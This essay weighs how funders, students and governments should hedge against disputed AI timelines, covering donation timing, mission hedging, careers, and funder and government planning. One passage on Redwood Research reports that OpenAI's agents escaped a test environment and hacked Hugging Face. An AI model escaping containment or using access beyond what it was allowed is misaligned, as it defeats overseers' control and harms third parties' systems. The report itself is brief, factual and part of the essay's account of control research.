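Its main argument is that other donors' investments will grow too. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If they wait until the money has grown tenfold, donors with AI wealth will also have ten times as much and could be giving $1 trillion a year. The first donor's share would then fall from 50% to 1%.

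Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of funding, which implies very steep diminishing returns. Even with square-root returns, waiting would do only about 38% as much good as giving now. But if AI labour tripled the good that a given sum could do, waiting would do slightly more good than giving now. So the dispute depends heavily on how much better the opportunities will be, which neither side has measured.

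Giving now can also create those later opportunities. New organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and funders learn from the results of their grants. MacAskill agrees that the best use of money today may be to prepare for larger gifts later, while Manifund thinks much ordinary giving already does this. A gift can sometimes raise more for charity than investing the money would. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of an earlier MacAskill paper cites an estimate by Giving What We Can that each dollar donated to it eventually brings its top charities $100. The charity was estimating its own impact, but even a small fraction of that return would beat most investments over a few years.

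Some of the best opportunities have a deadline. Money that arrives after an election can't affect the result, and a student who has already chosen a career is harder to recruit. Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on *Contra MacAskill*, argues that by the time a patient donor is ready to spend, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of money. That seems too strong, since a long struggle with an uncertain result is also possible, but the argument is still a good reason not to save almost everything.

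A funder can also buy AI labour now. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* recommends that funders spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years and aggressively look for ways to use automated labour. A funder could start with tasks that today's models do well and scale up as the models improve, so that it learns to manage AI workers before it has to do so in a hurry.

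### Mission hedging

A funder that saves has to choose what to invest in. *Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value in the scenarios where money is most needed. If fast AI progress makes safety work more urgent, a funder might buy shares in AI companies so that it has more to spend if progress is fast.

Suppose the example funder invests $10 million for two years. An ordinary fund would turn it into $11 million whether or not AI comes early. An AI fund would turn it into $20 million if AI is coming early and $5 million if it isn't, which also averages $11 million at 40% credence in early AI. If money is equally useful in both futures, the AI fund does about 6% less expected good, because with square-root returns a 40% chance of having $9 million more doesn't make up for a 60% chance of having $6 million less. If the same work does three times as much good in the early future,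 the AI fund does about 12% more. But if the fund had the same odds of each payoff and its price were unrelated to AI progress, it would do about 6% less good even in this second case.

So the hedge works only if money matters much more when AI progress is fast and the assets track that progress. A 2022 model tested this for AI safety donors by comparing investing their next dollar in an AI hedge with investing it in an ordinary diversified portfolio enlarged with borrowed money.

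One input to the model was an estimate of how much the pace of AI progress varies from year to year. The standard deviation was about 15% based on AI test scores, 18–20% based on US industry revenues, and only 4–9% based on changes and disagreements in AI forecasts. Across industries, revenue growth and share returns had a correlation of about 0.2. AI test scores had a correlation of 0.17 with chip shares and 0.15 with the S&P 500. A simple hedge might reach a correlation of 0.3 at best, and 0.5 seemed a reasonable upper limit for a carefully built one.

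The hedge usually did worse. In the model, an AI fund had an expected return of 7% a year, while a global portfolio of shares and bonds had an expected return of 5% but was much less volatile. A donor who borrowed at 2% to buy more of the global portfolio could raise the expected return to 12%, with about the same risk as holding a single very large company's shares. That donor might end up with more money than with the hedge even if AI progressed quickly. The table shows the correlation at which the hedge began to do better.

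| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation the hedge needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | No plausible correlation was enough |

The hedge did worse than a portfolio of shares picked for traits that have predicted high returns in the past, even on optimistic assumptions. It also did worse in every reasonable version of a second model, in which money grows until AGI arrives.

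The result is weaker for donors who can't or won't borrow to invest, and they should probably do some mission hedging. The result also depends on the assumption that AI shares don't beat the market. If they beat it by just one percentage point a year, the hedge would beat the worldwide portfolio, but that would be a reason for any investor to buy them, not a reason to hedge. The modeller admitted to more or less making up the formulas for how useful money is at different speeds of AI progress, and gave a 70% probability to the conclusion that donors shouldn't add a mission hedge. Buying AI shares might also speed up AI, which would be another reason not to buy them.

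The data are now old, and investors can buy shares in Anthropic, the first company devoted entirely to AI to go public. That might allow a better hedge, but its first days of trading weren't encouraging. On November 10, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 19, and after briefly passing $111 they settled near $97. They fell 8.5% the next day (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*) and were below $83 by November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Tangermann describes investors worried about debt, data-centre spending, a scandal at Nvidia and a less friendly Congress. None of these means that AI is improving more slowly. A few days of trading are weak evidence about the correlation over several years, but a funder that needs its money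 by 2029 may not have several years to wait.

### Donors whose wealth is already in AI

Many of the people expected to fund AI safety already own far more AI shares than they would need for any hedge. About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly hold $232 billion of the company's shares between them (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). According to The Counterfactual, Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in shares. Informal estimates of how much might eventually go to AI safety range from $40 billion to $100 billion, with most of the money coming from Anthropic.

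Each 10% fall in Anthropic's share price takes about $23 billion off its employees' holdings. Employees have to wait some months after the listing before they can sell, so most could not sell during the November fall. *We need unhobbled donors* suggests that they borrow against their future giving. That would get money to urgent projects sooner, but someone who borrows half the value of their shares will have nothing left if the price halves.

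The AI safety field has already lost a major source of funding that was concentrated in one industry. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed the following month.

AI wealth is likely to be plentiful if AI advances quickly and scarce if it disappoints investors, so long-timeline work could lose its donors just when it is needed. Suppose AI-rich donors end up with $100 billion if AI comes early and $25 billion if it comes late. With square-root returns, an extra dollar from another donor would then do twice as much good in the late future, all else being equal. That favours holding ordinary assets. If the same work did three times as much good in the early future at equal funding, the extra dollar would still do more good there, but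 only 1.5 times as much.

These donors may also hesitate to support a pause in AI development that would make them poorer, and some groups can't accept their money. METR, for example, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. A funder with no stake in AI companies can support a pause and fund these groups now.

The example funder should spend the $31 million for short-timeline work well before 2029, which leaves that money little time to grow. It will hold some of the other $69 million for longer, and should probably keep most of what it holds out of AI shares. If AI progress stalls and those shares collapse, the funder may then be one of the few still able to pay for the next class of doctoral students.

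## How should people choose training and jobs under disputed timelines?

Most people should choose the single path on which they would do the most good, considering both early and late AI timelines, and leave other people to prepare for the futures that path doesn't suit. A foundation can move its last million dollars from doctorates to emergency planning, but a student can't split a career the same way, with 31% for emergency planning and 69% for a doctorate, because someone who stops a third of the way through a doctorate is usually much less than a third as useful as someone who finishes.

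A community can hedge by dividing its members between early and late timelines, even if each person prepares for only one. Suppose 100 people share the example funder's credences, and the results of each kind of work grow with the square root of the number of people doing it. As with the funder's money, the best division is 31 people preparing for the early date and 69 for the late one. If each person prepares for the date they think more likely, all 100 prepare for the late one, and the community does about a sixth less good than it could have. People therefore have reason to consider what others are doing as well as the forecasts.

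People also need to earn a living, and a student who plans around the wrong forecast may end up with no degree and no job. Some caution is reasonable even if it reduces the good a person can expect to do.

### Train first or start work now?

Suppose someone could start direct work today and do 1 unit of good a year, or train for five years and then do 3 units a year. The work counts only until transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in *T* years, starting now yields *T* units and training yields 3(*T* − 5), so training does more good if arrival is more than 7.5 years away.

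If AI will arrive in either three years or fifteen, starting work now yields 3 units if it arrives early and 15 if it arrives late, while training first yields 0 and 30. At the example funder's 40% credence in the early date, training has an expected value of 18 units and starting now has 10.2. Training is better unless credence in the early date exceeds 83%, or 63% if work counts triple in the early case because it has more leverage.

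These thresholds depend heavily on how far away the later date is. Starting now is better if the probability a person gives to arrival in three years is above the threshold in the table.

| Later date | Equal leverage | Early-future work counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 25% | 10% |
| 10 years | 63% | 36% |
| 15 years | 83% | 63% |
| 25 years | 92% | 80% |

The model leaves out several points in favor of training. For instance, a student can leave early. If they could tell after one year that the early date was right and left to start work, they would still do 2 units of good, and the 83% threshold would rise to 94%. Some training is also useful while it's going on. If each year of a doctorate produced half a unit of useful research, the threshold would be 92%.

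Work may also keep its value after AGI arrives. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI, according to its primer *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*. The primer draws on evidence up to about the end of 2024. If work kept counting for five years after AGI arrived in 2029, training would still come out ahead in this early scenario, by 9 units to 8.

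But AI may change what the training is worth. If AI took over so much of a trained person's job that they added only 1.5 units a year, training would yield nothing in the early future and 15 units in the late one, the same as starting now.

### Ord's advice on slow projects

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a company, writing a book or rising through a government department. A book he considered writing would need five years to have much influence, counting from the start of planning to at least a year after publication. The one-in-five chance of it coming too late would reduce its expected value by only a fifth.

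Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. There was time after all, and he often meets people who work on these risks because they read it. This fits his guess that when the best option takes five to ten years, it stays the best about half the time.

The forecasts of November 2026 make slow projects harder to justify. If a slow project has a chance *q* of coming too late, it has to be 1/(1 − *q*) times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing. At Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 raises the requirement to between 1.5 and 2.9 times, and that leaves out the chance that AI reaches this level in the four years after that. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80%, a book would have to be five times as good as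 a quick project.

Fewer slow projects would pass, but an option several times better than the next still could. The AI Futures Project's threshold also differs from Ord's, since the world might take a few years to change after such a system exists. Someone who agrees with Erdil that full automation is probably more than a decade away can stay fairly close to Ord's original arithmetic.

At 80% credence in arrival in three years, training for five years still narrowly beats starting work now, by 6.0 units to 5.4, if the alternative date is fifteen years away. If the alternative is ten years away, starting work now wins by 4.4 to 3.0. People who accept the November update probably shouldn't put all their remaining probability on a date as late as 2041, so most of them should favour work or short training.

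### Doctorates

The main argument for a doctorate is that it trains people to choose research questions. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, the researcher Adam Gleave argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing research leads, the people who decide what a team should study. But he doesn't think most people in AI safety need a doctorate, and he recommends that someone who wants to be very good at running experiments join a strong team as a research engineer.

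*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* objects that a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and that students learn slowly during it. They may wait months or years to find out whether a project worked, and may see their supervisor only once a week. Companies and non-profits usually offer more frequent feedback, though a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

According to *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, people should think less about median forecasts and more about whether a particular doctorate suits them. The worked example mostly supports this. At 40% credence in the early date, five years of training has to make someone at least 1.7 times as productive to be worthwhile, and at 60% this rises only to 1.95. Doctorates probably differ by much more than that in how much they raise productivity. But at 80% the figure is 2.7,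 so timelines start to matter for people who are fairly sure that AI will come soon.

Applying to a PhD program is a much smaller commitment than enrolling in one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people apply even if a PhD isn't their first choice, because jobs in AI safety are very competitive and missing a deadline usually means waiting another year. Someone who applies this winter can decide next spring, after seeing several more months of AI progress.

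A doctorate is also worth less if hundreds of similar people are already doing one, so applicants should find out how many others are training for the same work.

### Leaving university early

A few students have left university because they expect AGI soon. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* describes one who feared she might not live to graduate. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate estimates that about ten students in Boston have dropped out or taken leave over AGI in the last three years, and expects many more to follow.

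When friends asked whether they should leave university, the graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time job in AI safety was a good reason to leave, but a vague plan to study alone and look for work was not, because students can do both while enrolled, without leaving a gap in their CV.

The graduate also hedged within the degree by designing a major that avoided courses with heavy problem sets, which freed up hundreds of hours for safety research. But this meant skipping some advanced statistics that would now be useful at work.

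Others give similar advice. Someone replying to *How do I plan my life* strongly discourages almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from leaving university without an excellent alternative. A commenter on *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* who left because of AI advises against it, partly because AI progress may turn out to be slow.

Leaving is less risky if the student can come back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, left Stanford in 2005 and has said he could always have returned, according to Fortune (2025). A student with a good job offer can ask for a leave of absence before withdrawing. This works less well for international students, who may need the degree to stay in the country. The Harvard graduate would probably have left by the third year if not for that need.

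Long professional degrees are the hardest choice under disputed timelines. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reports Jad Tarifi's argument that AI will catch up before students graduate. But AI can match a doctor's knowledge without replacing the doctor. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd pointed out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their employment has risen despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. This evidence is much more reassuring for current radiologists than for someone who starts medical school in 2027 and won't practise independently until the 2030s.

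### First jobs and career capital

*Career capital* means the skills, connections and credentials that help someone do more good later. The 80,000 Hours primer suggests that people under 24 focus on building it and people over 30 on using what they have, while those in between could do either. For people with some work experience, it recommends 20–200 hours of background reading and networking before they apply for jobs. It advises beginners to try for entry-level jobs or fellowships straight away, though they will probably need one to three years to build skills first.

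The primer also says that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. In the simple model, this holds if AI is more than 4.3 years away. The training is therefore a reasonable bet under Ord's forecast but a poor one under the AI Futures Project's, unless work stays valuable for a few years after AI arrives.

An entry-level job can avoid the dilemma, because a junior employee learns while doing useful work. But these jobs can be hard to get. Todd expects that as AI does more routine work, many organisations will need fewer junior staff and more managers to oversee AI agents. A beginner who waits three years for a better first job may therefore find fewer available.

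Todd suggests looking for skills that are hard to automate fully, make AI more useful, produce something society would buy much more of, and can't be learned quickly by other people. Electricians working on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises. Accountants are less safe, since most people need their accounts done only once a year, however cheap accounting becomes. Even so, Todd wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because consultants still earn much more and the gap could take a long time to close.

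Software skills are harder to judge. The primer recommends learning machine-learning engineering, but in August Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was November 2027. Todd responds that the part of a job humans still do becomes more valuable as AI does the rest. Engineers now review code from many AI agents and report being busier than before. Todd recommends moving to other work when that last part is automated too, which requires people to notice in time and have other work available.

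Karnofsky gave a more general answer in 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. He thought most people wrongly guess where they will be working in ten years, so they should become very good at something that transfers between jobs, such as managing people or communicating ideas. They should also be ready to switch, which takes savings, contacts in the new field, and a willingness to move or accept a large pay cut. He was thinking about careers lasting decades, but savings and contacts are just as useful to someone who may need to change jobs in 2028.

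Not everyone needs to work on AI. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, it still said that some people would do more good working on something else. It suggested that people in any field consider whether to choose work that produces results sooner.

### Who should prepare for which date?

Seniority and position matter because some people can contribute sooner than others. In the interview, Todd compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years rising through government, and guessed that the official could help 10 or 100 times as much. A graduate's ability to help grows quickly, while each person's leverage falls as more people start working on AI. Todd suggests aiming for the year when the curves for ability and leverage cross. Strictly, the best year is the one with the highest product of ability, leverage and probability, but Todd sensibly concludes that young people should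 usually prepare for somewhat later dates and established people can concentrate on early ones.

The worked example gives the same result. Suppose an official already does 3 units of good a year and could do 4 after five years of training. Training would increase the total good the official does only if AI were more than 20 years away, so the official should keep working whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2041. The student who can go from 1 unit to 3 should train, even though the two agree completely about the forecasts.

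Access matters as well as skill. Someone inside an AI company may be able to change how it tests its next model, and an official may be able to get an emergency plan approved. A student starting today would struggle to gain such access by 2029. Access may also not last, since different companies could lead the field and a different government could be in power by 2035. People who have it now should therefore plan more for short timelines. Forethought adds that their work wouldn't be wasted if advanced AI came later, because it would build a research community that could turn to other problems. By contrast, it thinks recruiting school and university students is worth much less if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027.

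This advice tells officials to stay in office and students to stay in education, and its convenience for both groups is a reason to be wary of it. Some students can do useful work much sooner than they expect. Todd says people without a background in AI can move into policy, communications or operations within a couple of months, and that organisations working on AI risk badly need operations staff. A student who is good at organising events or managing budgets may have no reason to wait for a doctorate.

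People who start early can also become senior sooner. Around 2015 and 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to work on AI. According to Todd, those who followed that advice are now often senior in safety teams, non-profits and governments. Todd almost regrets not having done the same.

### How graduates of AI safety training have fared

The best data come from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 per place. The summer programme lasted twelve weeks and offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing.

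MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Such figures are uncertain. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 46% of alumni had replied. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

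A third survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and treats the results as an upper bound. The results are also hard to interpret. The figures for each cohort imply that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so many must have been counted in both categories. However, the accompanying summary gives the first figure as 50–80% or more. Alumni most often said MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30) and providing professional connections (24).

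A job at an AI company isn't always a success for a safety programme. In the 2024 survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on the early training of Anthropic's models. Whether people see that work as helpful or harmful depends partly on whether they think a safety-minded company should be at the frontier of AI development.

None of these surveys compares fellows with similar people who didn't get in. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, so many fellows would probably have found good jobs anyway. It could learn more by following up with people on its waiting list, who nearly got in.

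If a twelve-week fellowship makes someone only 10% more productive, they recover the lost time in about two and a half years. That makes it a reasonable choice even for someone with quite short timelines, if they can get a place. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year, so a rejected applicant can try again within months.

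## How have funders and governments actually hedged?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, spreads its money across several timelines and worldviews. Most other large funders prepare for one kind of future, but they disagree about which, so the field is more diversified than most of its members. Governments have considered several futures on paper, but it is hard to trace any spending to those exercises.

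### AI's share of Coefficient Giving's money

Coefficient Giving took up AI safety as a side bet about ten years ago because an unlikely event with a very large outcome deserved attention, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI safety received about 12% of the organisation's giving from 2017 to 2024, according to an analysis cited by Longterm Wiki. The organisation's own figures suggest that the share was already above 12% by 2024 and has risen quickly since.

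| Year | AI commitments | Total giving | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | About $670 million | About 25% |
| 2025 | $351 million | Over $1 billion | About 35% |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | $2 billion or more | Roughly half |

The 2024 total follows from Berger's statement in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that giving grew by more than 50% in 2025.

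The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile. In September, Smith reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion. But it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI, had promised $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. That comes to over $2.15 billion, not counting any money for farm animals. One total may count multi-year grants in full while the other counts only a year's payments.

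Coefficient Giving hasn't cut its other spending to fund more AI work. On these figures, its spending outside AI rose from about $500 million in 2024 to $650 million in 2025 (including over $400 million for people and farm animals), and will reach at least $1 billion this year. To spend that much, it has accepted less cost-effective grants, halving its funding threshold this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026).

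In July, Coefficient Giving said the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations might be a one-off surge. Four months later, it promised another $3.5 billion (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over 2027 and 2028. If the malaria money is spread evenly, core grants and malaria will together receive $2.5 billion in 2027. AI commitments would have to grow about two and a half times in a year to match that, so AI's share may well fall.

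The announcement came about three weeks after the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, but Reid's reasons have nothing to do with AI timelines. Reid expects saving lives to become more expensive as other donors arrive, which should happen soon, and says charities need time to expand. A funder that expected transformative AI in 2029 might also spend sooner, so someone who saw only the grants could take them for a bet on short timelines. They could just as easily see a hedge against disappointing AI progress, since malaria nets save lives however AI develops.

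Forecasts about AI do affect a small part of Coefficient Giving's health portfolio. In June, it offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It has also pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation announced in October. The nets will get more money if those investments do well.

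### How timelines shape its AI grants

Berger describes a "diversified approach" within AI that favours work likely to help in many futures. One team, led by Claire Zabel, plans only for short timelines. It finds and starts projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. The other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving's descriptions of Zabel's team don't include a budget, so outsiders can't tell from them how large the short-timeline bet is.

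Spending has grown faster than planned. In March, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By September, the organisation was on course to nearly triple its AI giving. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions help most if time is short, but they are still useful if it isn't, as long as quicker investigations don't lead to many more bad grants.

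The large grants don't look like a bet on 2027 alone. This year Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's grant will run until about 2029, but that is only weak evidence about the forecast behind it, because funders often make grants this long to give an organisation stability.

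### Why outsiders can't read a forecast from a portfolio

Funders rarely label grants by the AI timeline they assume, and nobody appears to have published a count of how much AI safety work suits each timeline. Such a count would be difficult because a project's use can change. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research fellowship. At the time, this was a long-term investment in building the field. MATS now supplies safety staff to AI companies and governments, so the same grant would also help if AI arrived next year.

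Redwood's work has also had an urgent use. In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker reports founding more new organisations because timelines have shortened, even though this sounds like long-timeline work. The grantmaker says existing groups hadn't filled important gaps and waiting for applications was too slow.

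The measured share of funding suited to short timelines would also depend on how the count treated projects that help whether AI comes early or late. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has $20 million in work that helps only if AI comes early, $30 million in work that helps only if it comes late, and $50 million in work that helps in both cases. The share suited to short timelines is 20% if the count includes only the first group, and 70% if it also includes the third.

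Even a perfect count wouldn't show what a funder believes. The example funder puts 31% of its money into short-timeline work because it has 40% credence in early arrival. A funder with only 18% credence would choose the same split if it thought work in the early future had three times the leverage. Two directors who each wanted the whole budget might also compromise on that split, and an outsider couldn't distinguish this internal politics from hedging.

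Staff shortages also affect what gets funded. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* suggests that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. A foundation that has funded little long-timeline work may simply have nobody free to assess it.

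### Funders that expect different futures

The table gives Manifund's rough estimates of what five large funders spend on AI safety alone. For example, Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $400 million, while Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Many kinds of AI safety work, across timelines |
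| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises major donors; runs funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Helping society withstand more capable AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly reducing the risk of human extinction from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |

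The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year across all its causes. In March it put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of "AI resilience", which deals with problems it considers inevitable as AI becomes more capable. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on life sciences and health (Fortune, 2026). In its plans, the foundation assumes that AI will keep improving and that people can adapt to it and benefit from it.

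Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is especially interested in restricting AI, for instance through speed limits and off-switches. About 86% of the fund's $34 million round in 2025 went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But Tallinn takes advice from several people. Twelve recommenders were divided among three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026, the fund planned to give $20–40 million and added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each worth $2–4 million, according to Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. Those three rounds would take about 30% of the total, so the 2026 plan is less concentrated on AI than the 2025 grants were.

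Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds safety research at universities, but most of its wider AI portfolio supports beneficial uses of AI and faster progress in AI capabilities. This split makes sense for a funder who expects AI to do a great deal of good and thinks researchers will have time to solve the safety problems as AI advances.

Other foundations focus on how AI is already changing society. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur and Ford, announced in October 2025 that it would spend $500 million over five years on areas such as democracy, education and work. The much smaller European AI & Society Fund gave €2.4 million in 2025 to groups concerned with subjects such as healthcare, migration and consumer rights, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). These are the projects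 that best fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although a funder could support them without an opinion on when transformative AI will arrive.

### Is the field as a whole diversified?

AI safety has become less dependent on one funder. Coefficient Giving provided around 70% of the AI safety money on Manifund's list in 2025, and should provide a little over half in 2026. If Coefficient Giving's forecast is badly wrong, other funders will control a larger share of the money than before.

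The funders on that list are less independent than they look. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons, a new funder, started with money from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes. With so few grantmakers, a mistaken view about timelines could easily spread among them.

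Much of the money also depends on the same companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would amount to about $37 billion, and Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

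Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI too. If three-quarters of the field's money rose and fell with AI shares, an 80% fall in those shares would remove 60% of the total.

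Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money would be worth much less in that world. But long-timeline work would still need donors. Foundations with older fortunes, such as those in Humanity AI, could fund it, but they would first have to take an interest in AI safety research.

### Government scenario exercises

On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security jointly with Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 possible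 futures for 2030, then chose five.

| Future in 2030 | Main response |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls near the level of 2026, but AI becomes easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is very capable and widely used but hasn't reached AGI | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors control superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to prevent war |
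| One actor controls a superintelligence | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control superintelligence | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Three of the five futures have superintelligence by 2030. The organisers favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them, so the list doesn't indicate how likely each future is. The scenarios also cover little of the middle of the range. In the stalled future, AGI is not expected before 2050, and the second future has no specified date. None explores in detail an arrival around 2038, Ord's median.

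The main recommendation was that governments prepare for all of these futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. Some of their proposals would work better across the five futures than others. Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons help whether progress stalls or continues. Promoting AI adoption is riskier, because in the second future a country can fall behind by using too little AI or become dangerously dependent by using too much. Their most ambitious proposal is to stop anyone from developing AGI until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Canada couldn't achieve this alone.

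The 2026 report presents its findings as preliminary and as a starting point for more detailed planning. It gives its authors' opinions and doesn't commit the Canadian government to any spending.

Britain's Government Office for Science published a similar set of scenarios in October 2023, before the country's AI safety summit. Its five scenarios for 2030 ranged from highly capable, unpredictable AI to AI that disappoints. Like the Canadian exercise, it fixed the year and varied what AI could do by then. That can show whether a policy suits different rates of progress, but officials also need to vary the date to learn whether the policy would be ready in time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest using 2027 and 2035.

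The British government launched its AI Safety Institute a few days after the scenarios came out. The timing doesn't show that the scenarios led to the institute, which grew out of a taskforce that ministers had already given £100 million that spring.
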